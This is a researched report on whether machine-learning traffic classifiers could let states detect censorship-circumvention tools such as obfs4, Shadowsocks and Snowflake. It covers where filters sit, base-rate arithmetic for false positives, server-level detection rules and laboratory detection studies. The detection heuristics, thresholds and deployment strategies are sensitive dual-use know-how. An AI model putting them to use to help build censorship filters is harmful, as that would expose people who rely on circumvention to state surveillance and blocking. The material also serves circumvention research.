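# Machine-learning traffic classification as a tool of state internet censorship: the evidence on its feasibility at national scale

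## How states filter internet traffic, and what a learned classifier would add

Internet censorship is the suppression of online communication that a government, or another body in power, considers harmful or inconvenient. Wails, Sullivan and colleagues report in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* that more than 60 countries control access to information. People in those countries get around the blocks with circumvention tools, which usually route a user's traffic through a proxy server abroad that fetches the blocked page and sends it back. To enforce its blocks, a state must therefore cut connections to proxies as well as to forbidden sites. This has become harder because the tools now encrypt their traffic and many disguise it as something else.

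A classifier is a program that labels a connection as circumventing censorship or benign. A learned classifier learns its rule from example traffic instead of an engineer's description of what to look for. Researchers have trained such classifiers since at least 2015, but it is still unclear whether one could work on a whole country's traffic with errors and costs that a state would accept.

Here, "the censor" means the state body, together with its contractors, that decides which traffic to block and operates the filtering equipment. A flow is one connection between two machines, identified by their addresses, their port numbers and the transport protocol.

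### Where the filters sit

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, by Hall, Aaron and colleagues, lists eight points on a network where traffic can be filtered, from international gateways to the user's own phone. For finding proxies, the gateways and the internet service providers matter most. Equipment at the gateways can inspect everything that crosses the border, but not traffic between users inside the country. Providers carry both kinds of traffic, and a state can easily identify them and compel them to cooperate.

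China built its national system, the Great Firewall, over decades at choke points in the country's network. Russia has thousands of privately owned providers and no comparable choke points, so a 2019 law required operators to install state-supplied filtering devices in their own networks. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, centrally controls these devices, known by their Russian initials TSPU ("technical means to counter threats"). In *TSPU* (2022), Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues tested four million Russian endpoints and found that over a million of them, in 650 networks, were behind at least one device. For 70% of those endpoints, the device was at most two network hops away. Cheaper computing made this placement practical, according to *TSPU* (2025), a DEF CON talk.

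Equipment also differs in whether it inspects a copy of the traffic or sits in its path. Deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment reads packet contents as well as headers and acts on what it finds. It normally works on a copy, which a splitter in the fibre sends to a cluster of machines while the original travels on. Slow analysis then does not delay the traffic, but some packets arrive before the analysis finishes, and the censor has to break the connection by means such as forged reset packets. TSPU devices sit in the path and can drop packets directly. ACF's *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the Russian opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, describes two layers inside them: fast hardware that accepts or rejects traffic by policy, and slower general processors that handle packets needing reassembly or closer analysis. A classifier that needs many packets and much computation for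 each flow would have to run in the slower layer or on a copy.

### The established methods

The simplest filter compares each packet's destination IP address with a blocklist. Routers need that address to deliver the packet, so it is unencrypted, and the filter works whatever protocol the traffic uses. But a router has room for a few thousand such entries at most, as Hall and colleagues note, and many sites may share one address at a large hosting company, so blocking one site can block others. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram by address in 2018, it disrupted the Microsoft Store and the PlayStation Network while Telegram stayed up.

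Censors can also interfere before a computer connects to a site, when it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's address. The censor can return a false answer or none. Users get around this by asking a different DNS server. Turkey blocked Twitter this way in March 2014, but the block was so easy to avoid that Twitter became more popular, until Turkish providers added an address blocklist. Mistakes in DNS filtering can have wide effects. In January 2014, a misconfigured filter in China sent requests from across the country to a single domain.

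The site's name appears again when the connection opens. In TLS, the encryption protocol behind https, the browser's first message (the ClientHello) names the site it wants, since one server may host many. This field, the server name indication or SNI, usually travels unencrypted, so a DPI device can read it and cut the connection. QUIC, a newer transport protocol, encrypts the message, but with keys that any observer can derive, so a device can still read the name with more computation. In 2020 China blocked every connection that used encrypted SNI, an early attempt to hide the name from observers, including innocuous connections. This is overblocking, the blocking of legitimate traffic by mistake or as an accepted side effect, and it affects little legitimate traffic while few people use the feature.

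Filtering by site name detects visits to forbidden sites but misses proxies whose names are on no list, so censors began to look for features of the circumvention tools themselves. Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton (2016), in *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship*, describe two early cases, both against Tor, a volunteer network that hides the destination of traffic by passing it through three relays. China matched a byte sequence in the first message from Tor's software, which offered a list of encryption methods unlike any other program's. Iran checked the expiry dates of TLS certificates, because Tor's servers used short-lived certificates and most commercial sites used ones that were valid for years. Signatures like these need little computation and make few errors, but they stop working once the tool's developers change the detail being matched.

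Censors use active probing to resolve doubtful cases. The censor connects to a suspected proxy server, tries the circumvention tool's protocol, and learns from the reply whether the tool is running there. China used this method very effectively against Tor. ACF says from its own experience that TSPU can also probe a destination in real time and accept or reject the user's request based on the result.

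### How circumvention tools responded

Encryption alone does not hide a tool, because most encrypted protocols begin with a readable opening exchange. Fully encrypted protocols remove that exchange, so every byte looks random from the first packet onwards and a filter has no fixed signature to match. Examples are Shadowsocks, which is popular in China, and obfs4, which disguises the link between a Tor user and a bridge (a Tor relay whose address Tor does not publish). These protocols rely on the censor letting through whatever it cannot recognise. But in 2020 Iran used a filter that allowed only three protocols on certain ports and blocked the rest, and since November 2021 China has blocked random-looking traffic with a few fixed heuristics. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, by Wu, Sippe and colleagues, reconstructs China's heuristics.

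Other tools try to make their traffic look ordinary. Early attempts imitated Skype calls or plain web traffic without running the real software, and they broke the imitated protocol's rules in ways an observer could check. Later designs put the proxy traffic inside TLS itself, which is how the proxy protocol VLESS commonly runs. A proxy operator used to need a domain name, a certificate and a plausible-looking website, all of which leave traces that a censor can look up. An extension called REALITY removes that need. *GFW Technical Review 11*, a blog post, explains that the proxy borrows the certificate of an unrelated, legitimate site such as www.microsoft.com. A visitor without the right key, including a censor's probe, reaches the real site through the proxy and finds nothing odd.

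Snowflake, another of Tor's disguises, routes traffic through the web browsers of volunteers. These proxies come and go, so a blocklist of their addresses soon goes out of date. The client first requests a proxy from a broker, over a connection that appears to go to a large cloud service. It then exchanges data with the volunteer's browser over WebRTC, the technology used for video calls in browsers.

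In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the Great Firewall. About 55% used "airports", underground services that sell proxy access by subscription, and 55% ran their own proxy (respondents could pick several tools). The survey recruited people through circumvention forums and channels, so the sample leans towards the technically skilled, but the results suggest that a classifier trained only on Tor's traffic would miss much of what a Chinese censor wants to block.

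### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides content. It does not hide that packets exist, how long they are, which way they go or when they pass.

One signal a filter can use is the randomness of a packet's bytes. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of bytes in the packet that have the value i. A packet of one repeated byte scores 0. The maximum is 8 bits per byte, but short packets cannot reach it, and a 100-byte packet can score at most about 6.6. Ordinary protocols have some readable structure in their opening packets, while fully encrypted protocols score high from the first packet. Packet lengths can also reveal fully encrypted traffic. Anonymous, Bock and colleagues point out that, unless the tool adds padding, each packet is exactly as long as the user's original data plus a fixed header.

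Proxy traffic inside TLS looks as random as any other TLS traffic, so a classifier relies mainly on packet sizes and directions. A user who visits an https site through a TLS proxy makes two handshakes, one with the proxy and a second, hidden one with the site. The hidden handshake follows the usual pattern of a short message up, a long reply down with the site's certificate, and another short message up, but it comes when an ordinary browser would be requesting a page. Random padding blurs this pattern without removing it. Timing is another clue. A proxy acknowledges the user's packets at once but must wait for the distant site before it can return any data, so the gap between acknowledgement and answer is longer than on a direct connection. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026), which presents a system that disguises proxies by reshaping these patterns, describes each flow with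 four numbers for each of its first 20 data packets: direction, size, delay, and the number of TLS records (the protocol's own units of data) that begin in it. Flow length can also help identify a proxy, since Snowflake's data connections last much longer than most UDP traffic.

A decision tree classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no questions about such measurements, for instance whether the median entropy exceeds some value and then whether the most common packet size is below another. Training consists of choosing, at each step, the measurement and cut-off that best separate the example flows. Wails and colleagues rebuilt an earlier detector of this type for obfs4, which computes summary statistics on the entropy, packet sizes and time between acknowledgements in a flow's first 30 packets. They trained it on 1,500 benign and 1,500 circumventing flows. A censor can easily get circumventing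 examples by running the tools itself.

Neural networks don't need the hand-picked summaries. The same researchers gave theirs the sequence of packets, with each packet represented by a number between −1 and 1 whose magnitude stands for its size and whose sign stands for its direction. They tried sequences of 100 to 5,000 packets. Convolutional networks did best. They slide small filters along the sequence, each of which responds to a short pattern, and combine the responses into one score. The operator then sets a threshold above which a flow counts as circumventing. With a higher threshold, the classifier flags fewer benign flows but misses more circumventing ones.

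Unlike a byte signature, a learned classifier does not require anyone to know beforehand which detail identifies a circumvention tool. Its results are statistical, however, and some will be wrong.

### Three things people call "AI filtering"

A censor can run a model on live traffic. The equipment collects the first packets of each flow, computes a score, and blocks the flow if the score is high enough. This is the use people usually have in mind, and it is the most demanding, because the model has to keep up with the network and every false alarm blocks a legitimate connection.

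Engineers can also keep the model in the laboratory, where they train it on captured traffic, study what separates the targeted tool from everything else, and write the finding down as a fixed rule, such as a range of lengths for the first few packets. They send only the rule to the filtering devices, which need no more computing power to apply it than to apply any other signature. Outsiders who probe the filter would see a fixed rule and could not tell how the engineers arrived at it. Part of the infrastructure for this exists. Geedge Networks, a Chinese filtering company whose internal files leaked in 2025, produces its signatures in a central system called the "Feature Factory", and devices in the field download them, according to Lantern's *AppSketch / AppSketch Works / App Sketch DB*, a partly machine-made digest of the leak by a maker of circumvention tools. Such a system can run entirely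 on handwritten signatures, so its existence is weak evidence of machine learning.

Finally, a model can rank servers for probing or closer inspection, so that a mistake wastes one check instead of blocking a legitimate user. China already uses this two-step approach against Shadowsocks, though it selects suspects with a simple rule. Alice, Bob and colleagues, a group writing partly under pseudonyms, found that the Great Firewall picks out probable Shadowsocks flows by the length and entropy of the first data packet, then sends seven types of probe to the server. A learned score could replace that rule. It could also combine many flows to the same server address over days (server-level detection) instead of judging each connection alone (flow-level detection). Tools built to withstand probes, such as REALITY, make the checking stage less effective.

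### Counting the errors

All claims about classifiers come down to four counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter sees 1,000 circumventing flows and 100,000 benign ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumventing flows | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign flows | 1,000 (false positives) | 99,000 (true negatives) | 100,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of circumventing flows that the classifier flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are circumventing. The filter flagged 1,950 flows and was right about 950, so its precision is about 49%, and more than half of its blocks would affect people who were not circumventing. Precision falls as circumvention becomes rarer. With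 twice the benign traffic, the same classifier's precision would be 32%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anything would score slightly higher than this classifier, whose accuracy is just under 99.0%.

Outside observers cannot easily tell how many false positives a censor will tolerate. Dixon and colleagues expected the tolerance to vary between countries and over time, citing Iran, which in February 2012 briefly interfered with TLS traffic generally, although almost none of it was used for circumvention. The accuracy required of a classifier therefore varies, and one that produces too many false positives for automatic blocking may still be accurate enough to list servers for probing.

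Cost is another obstacle. Hall and colleagues count DPI among the most expensive ways to identify traffic, and a learned model adds computation and memory for each flow on equipment that must keep up with a national network's traffic.

A separate question is whether any state uses a learned classifier now. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, from its leaked code. Hussain and colleagues cite the same leak as evidence that Geedge uses packet sizes and directions to recognise circumvention tools, but either a hand-written rule or a learned one could do that. Russia has announced plans for a filter that uses machine learning. For each of the three uses, the practical questions are whether the classifier is accurate enough for that job, whether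 it is cheap enough at national scale, and whether a censor is running it or only able to.

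## The arithmetic of finding rare traffic

The share of a classifier's blocks that are correct depends on the base rate λ, the number of benign flows per circumventing flow. In the invented example above, λ was 100 and precision was 49%.

### Precision and the base rate

Consider one circumventing flow and the λ benign flows that go with it. The classifier flags the circumventing flow with a probability equal to its true positive rate (TPR). It also flags, on average, FPR × λ of the benign flows, where FPR is the false positive rate. Its precision is therefore

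precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR × λ)

The best neural network that Wails and colleagues trained against obfs4 had a TPR of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.0029. With equal numbers of benign and circumventing flows (λ = 1), its precision is 99.7%. At λ = 1,000, the same classifier flags 2.9 benign flows for each circumventing one, so its precision is 1 / (1 + 2.9), or about 26%. At λ = 1,000,000, it flags 2,900 benign flows for each circumventing one, and its precision is 0.03%.

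For at least half of all flags to be right, the formula requires an FPR no higher than TPR / λ. Elahi, Murdoch and Goldberg (2014), in *Censorship Resistance*, give a similar rule of thumb that once the false positive rate is comparable to the share of circumventing traffic, much of what the censor blocks is legitimate. For 90% of flags to be right at λ = 1,000,000, the classifier could flag at most one benign flow in nine million, whereas the network above flags one in 345.

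The value of λ is uncertain. Wails and colleagues use 1,000 as an illustration but think the real figure is higher, because even the ninth most common TCP port on the network they observed carried only about 3 flows in 1,000. Their argument rests on plausibility, and λ could vary widely. If one person in a hundred uses a circumvention tool and sends a tenth of their flows through it, λ is about 1,000. If one person in 100,000 does, λ is about a million. The lower figure suits a classifier that recognises most tools in a country where many people use them, and the higher one suits a classifier for one niche tool. Some tools also bundle many of a user's connections into a few long ones, which makes circumventing flows rarer still.

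### Wrong blocks in a day

Suppose a country has 100 million internet users who each open 1,000 benign flows a day, or 100 billion in all. Both numbers are invented, but the total is not extravagant. The backbone link that Wails and colleagues use for comparison never carried more than 150,000 flows per second, which is 13 billion a day at full rate, so the country's traffic would fill about eight such links. If the censor blocked every flow that the obfs4 network flagged, a day would look like this:

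| λ | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 billion | 290 million | 78% |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 290 million | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 290 million | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 290 million | 0.03% |

The number of wrong blocks is the same in every row, about three per user per day, because it depends only on FPR and the volume of benign traffic. The amount of circumvention the censor stops changes with λ.

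A better classifier has higher precision, but its precision still falls as the target traffic becomes rarer. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for the handshake hidden inside proxy connections. It had a false positive rate of at most 0.0544% on an internet provider's live traffic and caught more than 70% of flows from every tool in its standard configuration. In the invented country, it would wrongly block up to 54 million flows a day, or one per user every two days. With a TPR of 70%, its precision would be at least 56% at λ = 1,000 and could be as low as 0.13% at λ = 1,000,000.

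### Examining less of the traffic

A censor need not run the classifier on everything. People who run proxies often rent servers in data centres, while most ordinary traffic goes to large platforms, so the censor can restrict itself to address ranges that belong to hosting companies. If the examined ranges receive a share b of benign flows and a share c of circumventing flows, the base rate within them is

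λ′ = λ × b / c

Suppose, again with invented shares, that rented servers receive 2% of benign flows and 80% of circumventing ones. If the censor classifies only traffic to those servers, a λ of 1,000 falls to 25, and the obfs4 network's precision rises from 26% to 93%. Wrong blocks fall from 290 million a day to 5.8 million, but the censor misses the 20% of circumventing flows that go elsewhere. If λ starts at a million, the same restriction lowers it only to 25,000, and precision is still only about 1.4%.

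China's filter against random-looking traffic works this way. According to Lantern's summary of the study by Wu and colleagues, the filter's rules would block about 0.6% of normal connections if applied to a university's live traffic. That is twice the obfs4 network's error rate. But the Great Firewall applies them only to certain ranges of popular data centres, and 98% of the addresses in the researchers' scan were unaffected. (This is a share of addresses, so it does not give b.)

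The Firewall also blocks each qualifying connection with a probability of only 26.3%. This random sampling does not change precision, because it reduces correct and mistaken blocks in the same proportion. It weakens the censorship only slightly, because a proxy user opens many connections. The chance that the Firewall blocks at least one of ten connections is 1 − 0.737¹⁰, or about 95%, and after a block it cuts that user off from that server port for 180 seconds.

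Censors can also narrow the traffic in stages. Elahi and colleagues expected them to run a lightweight test on all traffic, either for entropy or to exclude known protocols, and to run a more computationally demanding test only on what remained. A first stage that discards 99% of benign flows and keeps the circumventing ones lowers λ a hundredfold.

These gains assume that the classifier's FPR is the same on the narrowed traffic as on traffic in general, but it may well be higher. Benign flows that remain after an entropy test are the ones that look most like obfs4, and small services on rented servers are more varied than the big platforms. The obfs4 network's results also suggest a higher rate, since its FPR on traffic to the rarest ports was 0.58%, double its overall rate. A censor that narrows its search would have to measure the FPR again on the remaining traffic.

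### Judging servers instead of flows

Wails and colleagues get around the base-rate problem with server-level detection. Circumvention tools tend to send many flows to a few long-lived proxies, so a censor can combine the classifier's verdicts on all flows to one server (one address and port) and judge the server by the total. The classifier should flag nearly every flow to a proxy, where the expected share is the TPR, but only an occasional flow to a benign server, where it is the FPR.

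For each server, the censor counts the flows it has seen, m, and the flows the classifier has flagged, p. Once m reaches a minimum, η, it labels the server a proxy if p/m is at least τ = (TPR + FPR) / 2, halfway between the flagged shares expected for proxies and for other servers.

The minimum follows from α, the risk of a wrong label that the censor will accept for each server it judges. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent yes-or-no results can stray from its expected value. After m flows, the chance that p/m is more than ε away from its expected value is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). For a wrong label, p/m has to cross τ, which is a distance of ε = (TPR − FPR) / 2 from either expected share. Setting the bound equal to α and solving for m gives

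m = ln(2/α) / (2ε²) = 2 ln(2/α) / (TPR − FPR)² = ln(4/α²) / (TPR − FPR)²

and η is this number rounded up.

In preliminary tests, the obfs4 classifier had a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.00051. If α is one in a million, the numerator is ln(4 × 10¹²), or 29.02, and the denominator is 0.95949², or 0.9206. The ratio is 31.5, so the censor needs 32 flows. The threshold τ is 0.48, so the censor labels a server a proxy if the classifier flagged at least 16 of the 32.

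Because α is the risk for a single server, a censor that judges ten million benign servers with α at one in a million should expect up to ten wrong labels. Precision again depends on the base rate, which is now the number of benign servers per proxy. With a million benign servers for each proxy, an α of one in a million could still make half of the labels wrong. Reducing α takes few extra flows, since it enters the formula only through a logarithm. At one in a billion, the minimum rises from 32 flows to 47, and at least 99.9% of the labels would be right. A censor that classifies single flows has no comparable adjustment, because a stricter threshold quickly begins to miss circumventing traffic.

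The gap between TPR and FPR affects η far more than a low FPR does. A classifier with a TPR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.016 needs 530 flows for the same α because the two rates are close. The older decision tree that Wails and colleagues rebuilt flagged 6% of benign flows and had a precision of about 2% at λ = 1,000, but its TPR was 0.98. By the formula, it needs only 35 flows, three more than the neural network. On paper, then, a censor could do without the neural network.

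Xue and colleagues describe a simpler rule, which is to block a server once a single flow to it is flagged. They argue that a censor can tolerate many misses because a user's browsing session sends hundreds of flows to the proxy. At a TPR of 70%, four flows give a 99% chance of at least one flag. But false flags also accumulate. At the paper's upper limit of 0.0544% for the false positive rate, a benign server has a 42% chance of at least one flag after 1,000 examined flows and more than 99% after 10,000. A censor that blocked on the first flag would therefore block the busiest legitimate servers, unless it exempted them or checked each one first.

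### Errors that repeat

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent errors, so misclassifying one flow to a server must not make misclassifying the next more likely. This assumption is doubtful because a service's traffic patterns vary little between addresses or over a few days. Hussain and colleagues analysed about 12 million TLS connections at a regional American provider, using a measure of difference that runs from 0% for identical traffic patterns to at most 100%. Two random servers typically differed by 29%. Servers of the same service at different addresses differed by 0.36%, and a server compared with itself up to three days later differed by less than 0.4%. If a legitimate service happens to look like a proxy, it will probably look like one on every visit and at every address.

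An FPR of 0.0029 can therefore mean that the classifier misreads 0.29% of the flows to every service, or that it misreads every flow to 0.29% of services. In the first case, 32 flows are ample. In the second, more flows do not help, and a censor that judges ten million benign servers will wrongly block 29,000 of them.

The campus test of the method falls between the two, much nearer the first. It wrongly labelled about one server in 400,000, which Wails and colleagues note is close to the α they had chosen. The match looks like a coincidence, because Hoeffding's bound is very loose. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.0029, the exact probability of 16 flags in 32 flows would be around 10⁻³². The error almost certainly came from a service that the classifier repeatedly misclassified, and a smaller α would not remove errors of this kind.

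False positives concentrated on a few servers are easier to correct than millions of scattered ones. The censor can probe each server or have someone look it up, and adding a server to a list of exceptions corrects the error for every user. The censor may not bother, however, particularly for a small foreign site that few people in the country would complain about.

### Servers the rule cannot judge

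Under the rule, a censor does not judge a server until it has received η flows. Most servers in the campus data received only a few, and roughly a tenth received at least 20. Wails and colleagues think a censor would accept this limit, since it would still catch the most popular proxies. Even a private proxy can reach the minimum quickly, because one person's browsing can produce 32 flows in minutes. Tools that bundle connections take longer to reach it, and short-lived proxies may never do so.

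The count also has to be complete. Equipment at an international gateway can count most flows from the country to a given proxy. A device near the user, such as one of Russia's TSPU boxes, can count only the flows from its own part of the network, so these devices would have to pool their counts to classify a server that few people use.

Shared addresses are harder to deal with. Content delivery networks often host several domains at one address. In the data of Hussain and colleagues, the median was 16 domains per address at Akamai and 3 at Cloudflare. If a proxy shares an address and port with ordinary sites and receives less than half of the flows, the flagged share stays below τ and the rule labels the address benign. The censor could lower the threshold, but the required number of flows, η, then grows with the inverse square of the proxy's share. For a proxy that receives a tenth of the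 address's flows, η rises from 32 to about 3,150. Blocking that address would also cut off nine benign flows for each circumventing one.

### What precision a censor needs

Whether 26% precision is too low depends on what a mistake costs. Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship*, assume that the censor takes whichever action has the lower expected cost, given what it knows about the traffic. Let W be the cost of blocking a benign flow and M the cost of letting a circumventing one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a flagged flow is circumventing with probability q, which is the classifier's precision, then blocking it costs (1 − q) × W on average and allowing it costs q × M. Blocking is cheaper when

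q > W / (W + M)

A censor needs a precision of 90% if it considers a wrong block nine times as bad as a miss, and 50% if it considers them equally bad. At λ = 1,000, the obfs4 network is precise enough for a censor that considers a wrong block at most about a third as bad as a miss. At λ = 1,000,000, the censor would have to consider a wrong block less than 1/2,900 as bad as a miss.

Tschantz and colleagues do not estimate W or M for any country, and the two need not stay fixed. Elahi and colleagues point out that the cost of wrong blocks may stay flat up to some level of disruption and then rise steeply. They also model a censor that thinks in percentages of traffic instead of individual flows. Its satisfaction runs from −100 to +100:

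U = 100 − 200 × (1 − e^(C × ((100 − t)/D + f)))

Here t is the percentage of circumventing traffic that the censor blocks, f is the percentage of other traffic that it blocks, and C and D set its tolerance for errors. In the example of a tolerant censor (C = −0.015, D = 1.75), blocking nothing scores about −15, while blocking all circumvention and 0.29% of everything else scores 99. Such a censor would deploy the obfs4 network on every flow regardless of λ, which does not appear in the formula. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that the usual base-rate argument assumes the censor weighs each wrong block against each right one. A government may instead care only whether the internet still works well enough.

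Censors' past behavior suggests that most of them avoid blocking traffic by mistake. *SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016) compared academic research on circumvention with 31 measurement studies and with field reports, including 747 blog posts and 13,337 bug-tracker entries from the Tor Project. It found that researchers worried about complex statistical analysis of ongoing traffic, while real censors mostly examined the start of a connection or targeted the ways users obtain proxy addresses. The start of a connection varies little between users, but later traffic depends on what each person does, so judging it requires more memory and a trade-off between false positives and misses.

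Censors also chose tests that let circumvention through, rather than flag legitimate traffic, when monitoring equipment misses packets. If a rule flags connections that lack a packet ordinary traffic should contain, each missed packet can make a legitimate connection look suspicious. The rules in use looked for the presence of something distinctive, so a missed packet let a circumventing flow through. China's active probing errs the same way, since a lost probe leaves a proxy unblocked until the censor sends another. The same survey found no rigorous study to support the conjecture that the Great Firewall used machine learning.

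Replacing such rules whenever a tool changes takes time. After Tor gave its certificates a less odd but still fixed lifetime, Iran took about a year and a half to catch up. In the 2014 model, a learned classifier would reduce this development cost but increase the costs of running the system and storing data about each flow. Fifield argues in a Berkeley doctoral thesis that censors should be modelled by their priorities and limited resources as well as their capabilities. On that view, a learned classifier is attractive only to a censor that is short of engineers or in a hurry.

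The 2016 evidence stops in early 2015 and relies heavily on Tor, whose developers document blocking in public. It also contains exceptions. Tunisia in 2009 and Iran in 2013 allowed only approved kinds of traffic, and Egypt, Libya and Syria shut down the internet entirely for days or weeks. These episodes were rare and mostly came during political crises, when missing a target does the censor much more harm. China tolerates some wrong blocks from its filter against random-looking traffic even in ordinary times, but that filter needs only the first data packet of each connection.

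## Laboratory tests on collected traffic

Most published evidence on learned classifiers comes from stored traffic. Researchers record connections made by a circumvention tool and by ordinary software, train a classifier on some of the recordings, and count its errors on the rest. Such tests put no users at risk, and other groups can repeat them, but the results depend on what the researchers recorded and how they divided the recordings between training and testing.

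### Tor's disguises in 2015

Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, tested five of the disguises Tor then offered. Earlier researchers had mostly tried their detectors on small samples of artificial traffic, which did not show how often the detectors would wrongly flag real users' traffic. Wang and colleagues counted false positives on about 14 million TCP flows recorded at their university between 2010 and 2014, assuming that none came from circumvention tools. They generated the circumvention traffic by having a browser visit 5,000 popular websites through each tool.

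The researchers detected obfs4 and its predecessor, obfs3, without machine learning. Their test splits up to 2,048 bytes of the client's first message into eight-byte blocks and compares the blocks' entropies with those of random data. It flags the flow if the entropies are similar and the message has at least 149 bytes, the length of the shortest opening that obfs4 sends. The test caught every obfs3 and obfs4 flow and wrongly flagged between 0.24% and 0.33% of the flows in each of three campus recordings (the paper's summary gives a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.002). Just 685 server addresses accounted for 90% of the wrongly flagged TLS flows. The test also flagged every flow of RTMP, a video-streaming protocol that opens with 1,536 random bytes.

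A similar rule worked on FTE, a tool that makes encrypted data look like requests for web pages. Its requests had random-looking page addresses that were always 239 bytes long. A test for randomness alone matched about 4% of ordinary requests, and a test for length alone matched about 15%, but the two combined matched only 264 of some 10 million.

Meek was harder, because it sends its data through a genuine TLS connection to a large cloud service. The researchers trained decision trees on each flow's first 30 packets, using packet entropy, the most common packet lengths and the share of bare acknowledgements. The trees caught 98% of meek flows, with an FPR of 0.02% for meek over Amazon and 0.006% for meek over Google. Entropy helped for the unexpected reason that meek sends many acknowledgements without data, so its entropy statistics rest on fewer packets than those of an ordinary TLS flow,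 a difference that a developer could remove.

Almost all the false positives for the Google version came from one recording. The 2014 office network produced 837 in 1.2 million flows, while the two older recordings together produced five in 12.8 million, so the average of 0.006% describes none of the three well. The gap may reflect newer software on the office network. Some of the 837 could also have come from a few real meek users, whom the researchers would have counted as benign.

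Moving a classifier to a new setting reduced its accuracy more. The researchers generated their Tor traffic on an Ubuntu machine on the campus network, an Ubuntu machine on a home network, and a Windows machine on a home network. Decision trees tested in the setting where they were trained caught 99% of circumventing flows. Trees trained on the Ubuntu campus machine caught 88% of flows from the Ubuntu home machine and only 52% from the Windows one. Trees trained on Windows and tested on the campus machine caught 57% and wrongly flagged 12% of benign flows. A censor would therefore have to record examples on many kinds of device, which it can do.

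Wang and colleagues also tested an older way to detect disguised traffic, which is to look for places where it breaks the rules of the protocol it imitates. StegoTorus hid data in invalid files, including PDFs, so other researchers had proposed flagging invalid PDFs. Of roughly 10,800 PDFs in the campus traffic, 43% failed the check (the paper's introduction says up to 37%), partly because browsers often fetch a file in pieces. In another test, which compared how web servers answer unusual requests, only 3 of 9,320 popular sites answered as a StegoTorus server did.

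Five trees running together, one for each tool, flagged between 0.7% and 1.4% of the campus flows. That is far too many to block, but probing the servers behind them instead would create little load. In a simulation, the trees sent an average of less than one flow per second to the probing stage, and never more than 54.

Later evidence favoured the simple tests over the trees. Like those tests, China's 2021 filter against random-looking traffic judges a flow by its first data packet, using fixed rules. Wang and colleagues' tree for obfs4 wrongly flagged at most 0.46% of flows in any campus recording, but the version that Wails and colleagues later rebuilt flagged 6% on another network.

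### Data hidden in video calls

Some tools hide their data inside a video stream that their designers expect the censor to tolerate. Barradas, Santos and Rodrigues (2018), in *Effective Detection of Multimedia Protocol Tunneling using Machine Learning*, tested three of them. Facet plays a forbidden video inside a Skype call. DeltaShaper encodes arbitrary internet traffic as coloured squares in the picture of a Skype call, and CovertCast encodes web pages in the same way in a YouTube live stream. Each tool's designers had reported that observers could not distinguish its streams from genuine ones, but each team had used a different similarity test.

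Barradas and colleagues ran all the similarity tests on the same data. To catch 90% of Facet calls in which the hidden video was at half scale, the best test also had to flag 45% of genuine calls. For DeltaShaper, it was 51%. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, caught 90% of Facet traffic while flagging 2% of genuine calls. CovertCast was easier to detect, and the best similarity test found all of its streams with a 2% false positive rate.

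These experiments were small. The researchers recorded 60 seconds of each stream, mostly between two virtual machines on a local network, with 1,000 genuine Skype calls for Facet and 200 genuine live streams for CovertCast. The results refuted a claim that nobody could tell the streams apart, since one working classifier is enough to do that, but they did not show that a censor could use such a classifier. If one call in a thousand carried hidden data, only about 4% of the calls flagged by a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% would actually carry it.

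Training also required labelled examples of traffic from the tools. Methods that looked for unusual streams without labels gave no advantage, and those trained on partly labelled data produced many false positives. A censor would therefore need new examples for each new design, such as Protozoa, a successor described by Hussain and colleagues that replaces the encoded video frames inside a WebRTC call. Benign examples can also become outdated. In the 2018 tests, the researchers had to use the web version of Skype because the version Facet was built for was no longer supported.

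### Recent tests on fully encrypted protocols

Researchers have since focused more on the speed of obfs4 detection. In *CTS-OD* (2026), Huang, Zhang and Huang describe a two-stage detector. It reduces each flow to a few measurements from its early packets and compares them with typical examples of each class. Most flows are close enough to an example to be labelled immediately, and a classifier built from decision trees handles the rest. The detector reaches an F1 score above 99% and processes more than a million samples per second.

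F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it depends on the mix of traffic in the test. If the test contained equal numbers of benign and circumventing flows, an F1 of 99% could mean an FPR anywhere from nearly zero to about 2%. At λ = 1,000, an FPR of 2% means a precision of about 5%, while an FPR of 0.0001% means a precision above 99.8%. The abstract gives no false positive rate. *Dataset for CTS-OD* (2025), which describes the data, lists nine collections of ordinary web traffic and nine of obfs4, one for each combination of timing settings on the client and the bridge. Covering these settings is a strength, since obfs4 uses them to hide the timing patterns of its traffic. But the benign traffic is all web browsing, which leaves out most of the less common services that a national network carries.

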